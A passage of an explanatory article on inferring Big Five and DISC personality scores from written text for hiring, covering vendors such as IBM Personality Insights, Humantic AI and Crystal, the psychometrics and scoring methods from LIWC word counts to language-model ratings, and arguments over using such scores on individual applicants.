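# Inferring personality from written text in hiring: accuracy, discrimination and the case against decisions about individuals

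## Personality scores from text and their use in hiring

Text-based personality assessment uses software, instead of a test, to estimate a person's character traits from their writing or a transcript of their speech. Researchers developed the method mostly on social media posts. Since about 2015, software companies have sold it to employers, who can use the scores to find, screen, rank and promote people. The main dispute is whether employers should use the scores in decisions about individual applicants. Some people think they may, once studies have validated the scores for the job. Others think they never should, and some would allow only averages over many people.

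A woman applying for a customer service job might upload a CV and then write 350 words for an automated interviewer about a time when she dealt with an angry customer. Software turns her answer into five scores, perhaps 62 for openness, 71 for conscientiousness, 38 for extraversion, 55 for agreeableness and 44 for neuroticism. Products differ in what they show the recruiter. Qureos, a hiring platform in Dubai, added personality scoring to its AI interviewer in January 2026. The recruiter picks the traits that matter for the job and up to two questions for each, and the program asks a follow-up question when an answer is short. According to the company's announcement, *Personality Analysis* (Zehra, 2026), the recruiter then gets, for each trait, a score, a confidence level and a summary of behaviour based on the candidate's own words. RecruitingDaily reported that Humantic AI, which has sold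 personality prediction to recruiters and salespeople, put a single "match score" beside the trait scores on its dashboard.

Both the score and the confidence level are easy to misread. A score of 71 may be a percentile. Personality Insights, a prominent service of this kind until IBM closed it in 2021, returned percentiles by default, according to IBM's developer reference, *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*. On that service, a 71 meant that the writer scored higher than 71% of a comparison sample, so the number depended on the other people in the sample as well as on her. At Humantic AI, the confidence level depends on how much data the software had. It starts at 40% for a text of 300 words, and the program returns nothing for shorter texts. A high confidence level therefore means that the applicant supplied plenty of material. It doesn't show whether earlier applicants with the same level had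 the traits in question.

### What the numbers measure

The Big Five is the standard description of personality in psychology. It scores people on five scales: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (energy around other people), agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood). People differ by degree on each scale, so the Big Five doesn't sort them into types.

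The five scores usually come from a questionnaire on which people mark how well a series of statements fits them. Most text-based software learns to reproduce these self-reports. Job applicants may skew their answers to look better, which is one reason for the interest in observer ratings, in which someone who has known or watched the person scores them instead.

Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, collected both kinds of score for the same people. They paid 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $2 each to record a two- to four-minute video on a personal subject and answer a 60-item questionnaire, with 12 items for each trait. Three doctoral students watched the 177 usable videos and rated every speaker. The researchers then ran automatic transcripts of the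 videos through IBM's service, which scored 166 of them.

The most common measure in this literature is correlation, written r. It runs from -1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. According to Hickman and colleagues, IBM's own documentation gave an average correlation of .33 between the service's scores and the self-reports of Twitter users. At that correlation, if both sets of scores follow the bell curve, about 61 of every 100 people whom the software places in the upper half for a trait will also be in the upper half by questionnaire, compared with 50 by chance.

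Software that scored everybody twenty points too high could still have a perfect correlation (r) with the questionnaire scores. The mean absolute error (MAE) catches this mistake, because it is the average size of the gap between the predicted score and the questionnaire score. IBM reported an MAE of .12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that is small depends on how much people's scores differ. Suppose four people have questionnaire scores of .35, .45, .55 and .65. A program that gives all four of them .50, without reading any text, is off by .15, .05, .05 and .15, which averages .10. This is the guess-the-mean baseline, and for these four people its error is below .12.

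Reliability is the extent to which a measurement comes out the same when nothing relevant has changed, even if the date, the form of the test or the setting is different. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, treats reliability as a precondition for validity, though a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. It quotes a textbook standard from the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein. A reliability of .80 is adequate for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals, such as hiring, need at least .90 and preferably .95. On a scale whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in a person's score is 4.5 points at a reliability of .80, 3.2 at .90 and 2.2 at .95. Random errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of people, so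 the lower standard is enough for groups.

Ordinary questionnaires do not always meet the higher standard of .90. In the study by Hickman and colleagues, the internal consistency of the self-report scales ranged from .83 for openness to .92 for extraversion, and the scales for openness and agreeableness fell below .90. Internal consistency is only one form of reliability and measures how closely the items in a scale correlate. Agreement among the three observers ranged from .66 to .80.

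Convergent validity is agreement between a score and other measures of the same trait. IBM's scores for the interview transcripts correlated with self-reports at .18 for openness, .17 for agreeableness, and about .05 for conscientiousness and extraversion. For neuroticism the correlation was -.20, so speakers who described themselves as more neurotic tended to get lower neuroticism scores from the service. The correlation with the students' ratings of neuroticism was -.41. These results come from one modest sample of speakers who were not applying for jobs, and the two human measures did not agree much either. The students' ratings correlated with self-reports at only .07 for conscientiousness and .31 for neuroticism, with the other traits in between, perhaps because the students were strangers who had seen only three minutes of video.

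Criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome such as job performance, should matter more to an employer. If a conscientiousness score correlates at .20 with supervisors' later ratings, about 56 of every 100 people in the upper half on the score will be in the upper half on performance. A program could reproduce questionnaire scores accurately and still be useless to the employer if the trait has little to do with the job. Hickman and colleagues cite research in which personality ratings from coworkers, family and friends had roughly double the validity of self-reports, so it also matters which kind of rating a program is built to reproduce. Employers have used personality tests since the early 1900s, but a 1965 review found little evidence that the tests predicted anything useful about employees. Rhea and colleagues date the wider acceptance of such testing among occupational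 psychologists to the rise of the Big Five in the 1990s.

### Where the scores enter HR work

Personality scores from text can enter hiring as early as sourcing, the search for people who have not applied. At this stage the recruiter has no test results or interview, only a public profile. When the Nashville startup Crystal launched in 2015, Fortune (2015) described it as a tool for writing email. It sorted professionals into 64 personality types using social media and reviews on its own site, then suggested phrases to suit the recipient. Crystal later offered recruiters a browser extension that predicted personality in one click.

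Crystal's current system uses DISC rather than the Big Five. DISC is popular in business training and describes people by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Crystal's *Personality API methodology* lists job titles, skills, industries and certifications among the inputs, so the system does not depend on prose. It also gives some of the weights: "President" has a value of 13.14 for dominance, "Nurse" 8.33 for steadiness, and the skill "Cryptography" 13.82 for conscientiousness. A nurse and a company president will therefore tend to get different profiles even if neither has written a full sentence, and much of what the software picks up is occupation.

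Once an applicant has sent a CV, software can score that too. *New AI Hiring Tools Are Helping Recruiters Peak Under the Surface* gives the reasoning that candidates choose every word of a CV, consciously or not, so their wording may be a sign of their personality. But people follow conventions when they write CVs, and sometimes someone else writes them. Humantic AI acknowledges the problem of borrowed text and responds that language makes up less than half of its prediction. The rest comes from things like activity patterns and profile data, such as how many recommendations a person has given on LinkedIn. The company also says high accuracy requires more than 2,000 words of text, several times the length of an ordinary CV.

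To compare applicants with a job, Crystal generates an ideal candidate profile from the job title and description that the recruiter enters. According to *Crystal Knows Review 2026*, published by the competing vendor ZoomInfo, the hiring team can adjust this ideal through a survey, and candidates can either take an assessment or have Crystal predict their profile from LinkedIn. When Crystal predicts the profile from LinkedIn, the applicant's fit is the distance between its prediction about her and its prediction about the job.

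Interviews give the software more text to analyse. Sapia, an Australian company that formerly traded as PredictiveHire, runs interviews by text chat, with questions about past behaviour and hypothetical situations. Belfield's *How Text-Based Interviews are Replacing Personality Assessments* reports that two of the company's data scientists, Madhura Jayaratne and Buddhi Jayatilleke, found that personality could be reliably inferred from the answers alone, and suggests that a chat could replace the questionnaire. For video interviews, the software first transcribes the speech. Hickman and colleagues name HireVue and Quantified Communications as platforms with language-based assessments of this kind. HireVue's best-known output was an "employability" score rather than scores for the five traits, and for a time it also took facial expressions into account. *Hiring by Vibes*, by rawveg, reports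 second-hand that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of the score and language the rest.

Employers can also use the same scores after hiring, for team-building and promotion. Crystal sells "toolkits" on how a new hire may relate to a boss and direct reports. OrangeHRM, a maker of HR software, let managers view the "personality match" between a candidate and the team the candidate would join. This use falls between hiring and team-building, and could easily lead to the candidate's rejection. Receptiviti's executive and leadership assessment incorporates LIWC, a program that counts words in fixed categories. Use in promotion is the least documented. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, notes that many organisations already use personality assessments in decisions from hiring to promotion and training, and presents AI as an alternative to the questionnaires.

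The last use is measuring a whole workforce. In early 2021 Humantic AI offered "people analytics" teams a way to measure a company's culture and values without frequent surveys. In principle only the average matters for that purpose, but the software has to score each employee to produce it, and the same sales page offered to assess existing employees "instantly" whenever needed. An employer who buys the group measurement therefore also gets the individual scores, and only a policy prevents their use.

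### What vendors claim and what is known of use

Crystal claims about 85% accuracy for its predictions, and about 95% for profiles of people who have taken its own assessment, where the accuracy comes from the questionnaire. Humantic AI claims more than 85%. These figures are hard to compare with the research because neither company defines the percentage. It could be the share of people whose dominant style the software gets right, or it could be 100 minus the average error in points, so that 85% means an average error of 15 points. By the second definition, the program above that gave four people .50 without reading anything would be 90% accurate.

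Humantic AI also reports an average correlation of .71 across 16 factors, from a study of 120 people by the occupational psychologist Tom Janz. The company compares this with a published figure of .35 for IBM, but the two figures measure different things. Janz compared predictions with observed behaviour, whereas IBM's figure measured agreement with self-reports on five traits. A fair comparison would need to test both systems on the same people and traits, using the same measure.

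Crystal describes DISC as scientifically validated, but Rhea and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the commercial version, DiSC, for hiring and that its own producer advises against using it for pre-employment screening. *The Role of Personality Tests in Modern Recruiting Strategies*, published by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, quotes the HR consultant Phyllis Hartman making the same point. A framework can work well in a workshop on how colleagues like to communicate and still be a poor basis for rejecting an applicant.

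The vendors' long customer lists give little information about who uses these tools for hiring. Humantic AI has named Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal has claimed 90% of the Fortune 500, but Rhea and colleagues note that neither company separates hiring from other uses such as sales. Crystal's page for HR professionals carries nine customer testimonials, and only one, from the HR director of a window company, mentions hiring. The others are mostly about clients, emails and sales meetings.

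First-hand accounts from recruiters are scarcer. Cast UK, a recruitment firm, says its staff took up Crystal enthusiastically, and the first benefit it lists is better-worded LinkedIn messages to potential candidates. Writing messages this way doesn't reject anyone, but a recruiter who has read a candidate's profile to write one has still seen it when drawing up the shortlist. Surveys help only a little. *If Personality is So Important, Why Shouldn’t We Hire for It?*, from Truity, a company that sells personality tests, cites SHRM surveys in which 32% of HR professionals reported using personality assessments for executive roles in 2017, and 14% said in 2024 that they relied on pre-employment assessments to help with hiring decisions. The questions differ, so the drop may not be real, and neither figure separates questionnaires from scores that software infers from text. Recruiters themselves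 may not be able to tell which they are using, as the *TARAI Index*, a guide to AI in recruitment software, describes such tools as black boxes to many of the people who work with them.

Humantic AI has also shifted its emphasis from hiring to sales. In 2021 it invited employers to assess "100% of your candidates, not just the final 2%". In July 2026 it still listed recruiting teams among its customers, but for improving "hiring communication". By November 2026 it was using its homepage to sell "buyer intelligence" to sales teams, with DISC profiles of the people they hope to persuade. Crystal still markets a hiring product.

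### The end of IBM Personality Insights and what followed

IBM made Personality Insights generally available in February 2015, according to Courseplay, another seller of HR software. Developers could send it emails, tweets or forum posts and get back Big Five scores and estimates of the writer's needs and values. Recruiting software began using it within months. In July 2015 OrangeHRM (2015) announced NOVA, an applicant tracking system that used Watson, IBM's brand for its AI services, to build a personality profile from a candidate's Twitter account. NOVA drew the profile as a spider-web graph and could compare candidates with one another, or with existing staff, at any step of the hiring process. OrangeHRM says the team-matching feature described above was also a collaboration with IBM. *AiCruit*, a prototype built by undergraduates, used Personality Insights to match candidates to job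 profiles and picked the best on their scores for personality, honesty and recommendation letters.

IBM encouraged this line of work. In the slides *Cognitive Interview Scoring*, Medicke, a senior IBM engineer, introduced Chef Watson, a program that invents recipes, and argued that assembling a team is much like finding a recipe. Medicke proposed that Watson analyse CVs, cover letters, a candidate's "digital footprint" and video interviews to "inform the selection process". Personality would be one output among several. The slides show what IBM was offering but contain no results from any customer. Greenhouse's *Advancing the candidate experience with IBM* describes a later product, Watson Candidate Assistant, which chatted with job seekers and recommended vacancies to suit their personality, skills and interests.

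IBM's guidance on employment was much more general than its marketing. The developer reference for Personality Insights covers input formats, languages and percentiles, but has no rule about hiring. The closest guidance is in the discussion of AI in the workforce in IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, which states that assessments "augment, but do not replace, the hiring manager's decisions". Its example is a game that measures reasoning, with calibrated scores and a check for adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. IBM gave no comparable instructions to customers who used Personality Insights to score applicants' tweets. Training magazine's *Artificial Intelligence, Personality, and HR*, written when the service looked like an HR trend for 2016, said it might prove useful but warned that no single tool should guide decisions on recruiting,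 developing or keeping staff.

IBM deprecated Watson Personality Insights in November 2020. When a customer asked about its future on IBM's community forum on 16 November (Jones, 2020, *Watson PI Deprecated*), an IBM employee, Sean Sodha, replied that it had been "a frozen service for several years" and that IBM had decided to close it for that reason. He did not mention accuracy or hiring, so the closure is weak evidence for either side of the later argument. IBM stopped accepting new customers after 1 December 2020 and deleted the remaining instances on 1 December 2021. It offered no direct replacement, but suggested that another Watson service, which extracts keywords, sentiment and emotion from text, could form part of a substitute.

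Competitors quickly sought to replace IBM's service. In April 2021 a consultant in Bogotá wrote in the same forum thread that he had found other services that did a better job, and he recommended Humantic AI. Humantic AI published a page for customers who were losing IBM's service, with a table in which it rated IBM's prediction accuracy "High" and its own "Very High". It accepted plain text and Twitter names, as IBM did, and also LinkedIn profiles, documents and email addresses.

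The bigger change since then is that recruiters no longer need a specialist service. A recruiter in 2026 can paste a CV into a general language model such as ChatGPT or Claude and get five trait scores with reasons. Specialist services have adapted by connecting to these assistants. Crystal, for example, now lets Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and others retrieve its profiles. Workable, which many employers use to track applicants, has a connector for Claude with more than 40 tools. According to Anthropic's *Workable* page, these include tools for retrieving a candidate's record, moving them to another stage and disqualifying them. The connector has no personality-scoring function, but a recruiter can ask Claude for the scores and then act on them in the same conversation. This kind of use has no sales page, stated minimum word count or customer list, so its extent is harder to establish than that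 of any product above.

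## How the models turn words into trait scores

To score a text, software has to turn it into numbers and then apply a rule that connects those numbers with personality. Most methods derive the rule from data on people who have both written a good deal and answered a personality questionnaire. These methods differ in what they extract from the text and in how they fit it to the questionnaire scores. The newest method skips the fitting and asks a general language model for ratings.

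### Counting words in fixed categories

The simplest way to get numbers from a text is to count words. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has a dictionary that sorts common English words into categories such as pronouns, family, anger and work, and it reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. If 14 of the 350 words in an applicant's interview answer express positive emotion, her score for that category is 4%. Researchers call this a closed-vocabulary method because people chose the categories and their words before looking at any text. A word missing from the dictionary affects the scores only by adding to the total word count.

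Yarkoni (2010) measured how these shares correlate with personality, using far more text per person than earlier studies. He emailed nearly 5,000 bloggers, of whom 10% to 20% agreed to take part. The final sample was 694 blogs averaging 115,423 words each, written over about two years. Three-quarters of the writers were women, and the average age was 36. Big Five scores from a 50-item questionnaire were available for 576 of them. Yarkoni computed the share of each of 66 LIWC categories in every blog and correlated it with each of the five traits, for a total of 330 correlations.

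Some of the correlations are what most people would guess. Bloggers who used more anger words described themselves as less agreeable (-.23) and less conscientious (-.19). Neuroticism correlated with words about anxiety (.17) and negative emotion in general (.16), and extraversion with words about friends (.15) and second-person words such as "you" (.16). The results for openness are harder to explain. Openness correlated positively with only four categories of words, including articles such as "the" (.20) and prepositions (.17), and negatively with 37, including pronouns (-.21) and words about the home (-.20). Yarkoni interpreted this to mean that open people differ from others more in style than in subject matter.

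These correlations are all small. The largest of the 330 is .23 in size, so no single category accounts for more than about 5% of the differences between people on a trait. A few will be flukes, since 145 passed the threshold Yarkoni used and about 16 of 330 would pass by chance. A correlation with a whole trait can also hide opposite patterns among its facets. Within openness, people with strong artistic interests used more positive-emotion words (.18), and people who scored high on intellect used fewer (-.24).

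### From correlations to a scoring formula

Yarkoni was exploring which words go with which traits. Other researchers turned the table of correlations into a way of scoring strangers. At IBM, Mahmud, Zhou and colleagues (2014), in *Recommending Targeted Strangers from Whom to Solicit Information on Social Media*, wanted to find Twitter users who would reply to a question from someone they didn't know, such as how long the queue was at airport security. They suspected that friendly or outgoing people would reply more often, and they couldn't send a personality test to every candidate. So for each trait they took the categories with a significant correlation in Yarkoni's results, multiplied the person's share for each category by its correlation, and added up the products:

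raw score = (share 1 × correlation 1) + (share 2 × correlation 2) + …

van Mil (2020), in *Inferring Personality from GitHub Communication Data*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, used the same calculation on comments by software developers and normalised the raw scores afterwards.

Suppose the applicant's 350-word answer about an angry customer contains 28 uses of "I", "me" or "my", 14 other pronouns (mostly "she", for the customer), 21 articles and 42 prepositions. The table shows the calculation of part of her openness score, using five of the 41 categories that correlated significantly with openness.

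| LIWC category | Share of her words | Correlation with openness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pronouns | 12% | -.21 | -2.52 |
| First person | 8% | -.19 | -1.52 |
| First person singular | 8% | -.16 | -1.28 |
| Articles | 6% | .20 | 1.20 |
| Prepositions | 12% | .17 | 2.04 |
| Raw score | | | -2.08 |

The formula's output isn't tied to the questionnaire's scale, which usually runs from 1 to 5, so -2.08 can't be read directly as an openness score. Calefato and Lanubile (2021), in *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research*, rescaled the results to run from 1 to 5 before comparing them with self-reports. Rescaling requires choosing which raw scores count as 1 and 5. If these are the lowest and highest scores in the batch of texts being scored, an applicant's result can change depending on who else is in the batch.

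The overlap between categories distorts her score more. Every "I" in her answer counts as a pronoun, a first-person word and a first-person singular word, so the formula subtracts for it three times, with a combined weight of -.56. The three correlations mostly reflect one finding, that less open bloggers wrote "I" more often, and none is stronger than .21. If she replaced 14 of her 28 uses of "I" with words outside these categories, her raw score would rise from -2.08 to 0.16. People leave "I" out of a CV by convention, so she would tend to look more open in her CV than in her interview.

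A regression handles overlap better because it fits all the categories together. Its weight for a category is the change in questionnaire score that goes with a change in that category while the others stay the same. A correlation has no units and describes one category on its own, so it doesn't show how many points a percentage of words is worth. For openness, words about death have a correlation of .15, almost as large as that of prepositions. But if death words make up 0.1% of a text and prepositions 12%, death words add 0.015 to the raw score and prepositions add 2.04. Rare categories therefore have almost no effect on the formula's result, however informative they are. Measuring each share by how far it lies from the average writer's would fix that problem but not the overlap.

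If a model is calibrated, the people it scores at 4 should average about 4 on the questionnaire. When a text carries little information about a trait, such a model predicts a score close to the average. If its predictions correlate at .30 with the questionnaire scores, they should spread only about 30% as widely as those scores do. Stretching raw scores to fill the range from 1 to 5 produces extreme scores, such as 1.3 or 4.8, that the evidence can't support.

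Yarkoni's weights also came from blogs. In *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, another IBM study, Haber (2015) applied them to writers with at least 5,000 words of text from Twitter, email, or a large company's internal blogs, forums and wikis. An openness score that would be high on Twitter was at the low end of the range on the wikis. Haber advised renormalising the scores for each medium. With that kind of correction, the formula may be no worse than its successors. When van Mil subtracted each method's own average, Yarkoni's formula, Golbeck's model and IBM's service performed almost equally on the developers' comments.

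### Regression on a small sample

Golbeck, Robles and Turner (2011), in *Predicting Personality with Social Media*, fitted their model directly to questionnaire scores. Their Facebook application gave 279 people a 45-question Big Five inventory and collected their profile information. The status updates and self-descriptions averaged 26.6 words per person. After dropping everyone with fewer than ten words, the researchers had 167 people with an average of 42.6 words each, so a single swear word would make up more than 2% of an average person's text.

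LIWC supplied about half of the features. The rest came from the profile and included the number of friends, the share of those friends who knew each other (estimated from 2,000 sampled pairs), the length in characters of the person's lists of favourite books and activities, and whether the person gave a relationship status. Most of the answers themselves were too varied to use. For example, the 111 people who listed a religion gave 82 different entries, so the model used only whether someone had listed one.

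The researchers first ran an ordinary regression for each trait and used the resulting weights to combine each person's features into five composite scores. They added these scores to the other features, making 74 per person, and trained two learning algorithms on the full set. M5′Rules sorts people with if-then rules and fits a separate linear formula to each group. Gaussian processes predict a person's score from the scores of people with similar features. To test the predictions, the researchers split the sample into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

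The composite scores are a weak point in this test. Golbeck and colleagues describe creating them before the split. If the first regression used all 167 people, each person's questionnaire answers had already helped shape five of the features later used to predict that person's scores. With 69 features and 167 people, a regression on pure noise would be expected to reach a correlation of about .64 with the scores it was fitted to. The researchers report correlations of .48 to .65 for M5′Rules, but only .05 to .18 for Gaussian processes given the same features.

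The same group trained a companion model on Twitter posts, which is the Golbeck model that van Mil tested. Commercial products also use the closed-vocabulary approach. In *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, Golbeck (2016) ran the posts of nearly 9,000 social media users through Receptiviti's service. The average errors were 15% to 30%, higher than for other published methods, although the ordering of groups of people seemed more accurate.

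### Letting the data choose the words

A closed vocabulary covers only what its makers thought to include. Yarkoni analyzed individual words as well as categories and found that "hug" was associated with agreeableness, but LIWC has no category for physical affection. Dictionary words also change meaning with the setting. "Crude" is negative in a student essay and neutral in a report on the oil industry.

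Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, called the alternative the open-vocabulary approach. They used 15.4 million Facebook messages from about 75,000 volunteers who had taken personality tests. Their software extracted words and phrases of up to three words from the messages and kept 24,530 of them. It also grouped words that tend to occur together into 500 topics, without a human choosing the topics. The researchers then tested each word, phrase and topic separately against each trait, holding age and gender constant, and kept only the links that passed a very strict statistical threshold.

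Schwartz and colleagues found links between words and traits that a hand-made dictionary would probably miss. Neurotic people used "sick of" and "depressed" more than others did. Emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, snowboarding, church and meetings more, and introverts wrote more about anime and manga. Because the study was looking for psychological insight, it tested each word's link to a trait separately. Software that scores people needs the combination of words that best predicts the trait, so it will often drop a word linked to the trait because another word already carries the same information.

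Open-vocabulary methods need text from many people because most words are rare. Yarkoni found only 13 words that correlated reliably with conscientiousness in 406 blogs, while Schwartz and colleagues found thousands in a much larger sample. These methods also need a lot of text from the person being scored, because a model with weights for particular phrases gets no information from a short text that contains none of them.

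### IBM's word vectors

According to Calefato and Lanubile, IBM's Personality Insights relied on the LIWC dictionary until December 2016 and then switched to an open-vocabulary model. IBM researchers were scoring Twitter users with Yarkoni's correlations in 2014, so the early service may have worked in a similar way, but that is a guess. IBM never fully disclosed either model. The closest thing to a description of the later one is a research paper that the support page *Watson Personality Insights* recommends for the science behind the service.

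For *25 Tweets to Know You* (2017), Arnoux, Xu and colleagues recruited 1,323 Twitter users through advertisements. Participants shared their tweets and answered a 50-item questionnaire. In return, they saw their own personality scores. Each had written at least 200 tweets, and the average was 1,020. Most were young, with 23% under 18, 47% between 18 and 24, and only 3% over 54.

The method first strips links, hashtags, numbers and punctuation from the tweets and puts everything in lower case. It then looks up each remaining word in GloVe, a table that other researchers had built from two billion tweets. GloVe gives each word in the table a list of 200 numbers, called a word vector or word embedding, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Furious" and "irate" would have similar vectors, so a model trained only on people who write "furious" can still make a sensible prediction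 about someone who writes "irate". GloVe covered 92% of the words in the tweets, compared with 62% for LIWC.

Next, the software averages the vectors of all the person's words, which reduces hundreds of tweets to a single list of 200 numbers. Averaging discards word order, so "the customer thanked the manager" and "the manager thanked the customer" produce the same list. Finally, a Gaussian process for each trait compares this list with those of the people in the training data. A writer whose list resembles those of users with high extraversion scores gets a high extraversion score. In the usual set-up, a writer whose list resembles nobody's in the training data gets a score close to the average, so a formal interview answer could get a middling score because it doesn't look like a tweet.

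The average correlation with the questionnaire was .33, which IBM's documentation also reported. With ordinary regression, LIWC categories reached .24 and words and short phrases reached .26. Half of the improvement came from the vectors and half from the Gaussian process. The comparison is fairer than most in this field because all three methods used the same users and the same questionnaire, but it covered only tweets.

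The paper's title refers to a second test, in which the researchers trained the model on all the tweets and then scored people on a small random sample of their own. With 25 tweets, the new method did as well as the best earlier one with 200. By the paper's conversion, 25 tweets are about 375 words, roughly the length of the applicant's interview answer. But the model had learned from over a thousand tweets per person, and a random sample covers many days and subjects, while her answer covers one afternoon with one customer. Haber found that messages written close together resemble each other and give a less stable score than messages sampled from across a person's history.

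IBM's recommended minimum text length fell over the years. *Incorporating Emotion and Personality-Based Analysis in User-Centered Modelling* (2016), written while the service still ran on LIWC, gives it as 3,000 words, preferably of reflective writing. By 2021 IBM was advising 600 to 1,200 words, according to Calefato and Lanubile. Van Mil chose the same range for developers' comments, as a compromise between accuracy and computing effort, with an absolute minimum of 100 words. Haber estimated that the LIWC-based model needed 4,000 to 5,000 words, a length few applicants write, before a sample's score typically came within ten percentile points of the score from all of a person's writing.

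### Asking a language model

A general language model can rate a text without a dictionary or questionnaire data. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested such ratings with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The test used the last 200 status updates of each of 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire through a Facebook application between 2007 and 2012.

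The researchers instructed the models to "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions", to consider how personality might show in what people post online, and to return only five numbers from 1 to 5. Because the models could not take in 200 updates at once, the researchers fed them in chunks of 20, about 340 words each, and averaged the ten sets of ratings. They ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the results, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can rate the same text 3 on one occasion and 4 on the next. The three rounds agreed well, with correlations of .73 to .96. GPT-4's final scores had an average correlation of .31 with the questionnaire, somewhat lower than that of the best models trained on Facebook posts to predict personality.

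Averaging removes random error but not consistent bias. Both models rated people lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and higher on neuroticism, than the people rated themselves. These differences follow from the method, because the models were given no questionnaire scores for these people. A model's 4 for conscientiousness therefore has no fixed relation to a 4 on the questionnaire. Calibrating the models' scores to the questionnaire would require a sample of people with both kinds of score, and the method was attractive because it avoided that expense.

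GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and current models can read a few thousand words at once, so the text no longer needs to be split into chunks. The rest of the procedure still applies to anyone who wants consistent scores. A recruiter who pastes a CV into an assistant is unlikely to follow it and will probably ask once, in her own words, perhaps adding the job description. IBM's customers all used the same model at any given time, but a recruiter who writes her own prompt creates her own test, which changes whenever she rewords the request or the provider updates the model.

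The main alternative is fine-tuning, which again relies on questionnaires. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text. They show it texts by people whose trait scores they know, and adjust its weights until its predictions come closer to those scores. Then they test it on texts by other people. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* describes a study that fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on thousands of stream-of-consciousness essays by writers with known Big Five scores. The researchers also used a technique that traces a prediction back to the words that influenced it most, which is harder to do with a commercial chatbot.

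For hiring, the natural training texts are applicants' own answers to interview questions, which is the kind of data held by Sapia, the text-interview company described above. A model fitted to such answers has an advantage over prompting because it learns from people in the applicant's position who were writing in the same format, perhaps in reply to the same question, and its output is on the questionnaire's scale. But it needs questionnaire scores from many applicants, and it may not stay accurate if the questions change. It will also reproduce any self-flattery in the applicants' questionnaire answers. The choice of questions matters too. PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* reports on deep-learning models that scored people's conversations with an interviewing chatbot, and notes that the chatbot's default questions were not designed to bring out personality.

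### Associations and causes

Yarkoni's formula, the Golbeck regression, IBM's model and the fine-tuned language models are all built from associations between how people write and how they answer personality questionnaires. A prompted language model gets its associations less directly, presumably from the vast amount of text that describes character or shows it, but the researchers who tested GPT-4 could not say how it reached its ratings. None of these methods identifies why a person writes as they do.

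A model uses any feature that correlates with a trait in its training data, whatever the reason for the correlation. Its predictions can still be useful if the people being scored resemble the people in that data. In Yarkoni's blogs, the words that correlated with orderliness included "tbsp", "garlic", "carrots" and "routine". Tidy people may like to cook, or people who post recipes may think of themselves as tidy, but a tidy applicant who has never written about food gets no credit from those words. Golbeck and colleagues found that Facebook users with longer surnames scored higher on neuroticism (a correlation of .18). They suggested that a lifetime of misspelled names might make people anxious, but admitted that the link could be a coincidence. A regression will put weight on surname length even if the link is a coincidence.

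The associations also depend on where people are writing. *PsychAdapter* reverses the task, adapting a language model to write like a person with given trait scores. After training on tweets and blogs, the model produced coarse language for disagreeable people on Twitter and much politer language for disagreeable bloggers. An applicant writing to an employer has more reason to be polite than either. If disagreeable applicants write as courteously as everyone else, a model that learned to recognise them by their swearing cannot identify them.

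## Three positions on scoring applicants

People who disagree about text-based scores mostly agree on how the software produces them. They disagree about what an employer may do with the scores. Some would let employers use validated scores on applicants. Others oppose using the scores for any decision about a named person. A third group also objects to scoring applicants but accepts comparing averages, for example between two departments, because they think an average can be accurate enough to be useful.

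### Scoring individuals after validation

The case for scoring applicants with software starts with interviewers, who judge personality whether or not anyone asks them to. Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (2022), in *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions*, draw on social psychology research that separates deliberate judgements of character from effortless snap judgements. Interviewers should ignore their snap judgements, but experiments suggest that the two kinds mix without the person noticing, so an applicant's race, gender, age and looks can affect the result. Asking everyone the same questions and marking the answers against a fixed guide helps, but the interviewer still sees the applicant, whereas software that reads a text chat does not. The software can also read every applicant's answers, while in high-volume recruitment usually only a small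 fraction of applicants get to talk to a person.

Dai and her two co-authors worked for Sapia, the text-interview company described earlier, which also funded the study. They used data from more than 58,000 applicants, who answered five to seven open questions, such as one about a missed deadline, in about 110 words each. The applicants also completed a questionnaire based on HEXACO, a model much like the Big Five with honesty-humility as a sixth trait. The researchers gave BERT extra training on three million interview answers and then fitted it to the questionnaire scores. Its predictions had an average correlation of .37 with those scores. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites the result as evidence that conversation can yield valid inferences about personality. But the study tested the predictions only against applicants' self-reports, so it doesn't show that the software's assessments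 are fairer than an interviewer's.

An employer could avoid interviewers' biases by using a questionnaire, but an applicant who wants the job can usually guess which answers the employer wants. Some questionnaires include lie scales, which are sets of items for catching people who make themselves look too good. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, explain why these don't solve the problem. A conformist may score high on a lie scale without lying, and candidates with higher cognitive ability tend to score lower, perhaps because they recognise the items. In their study, self-flattery affected a chatbot's scores less than a questionnaire's, but the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

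In *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, Campion and Campion (2023) suggest, as a question for research, that text might show personality more subtly than a questionnaire and with no extra effort from applicants, who already describe their past jobs and answer questions on application forms. One reason for doubt is that applicants manage the impression they make in interviews as well as on questionnaires, as *Leveraging deep learning for the detection of socially desirable tendencies* points out. Another is that a model like Sapia's copies any self-flattery in the questionnaires it learned from.

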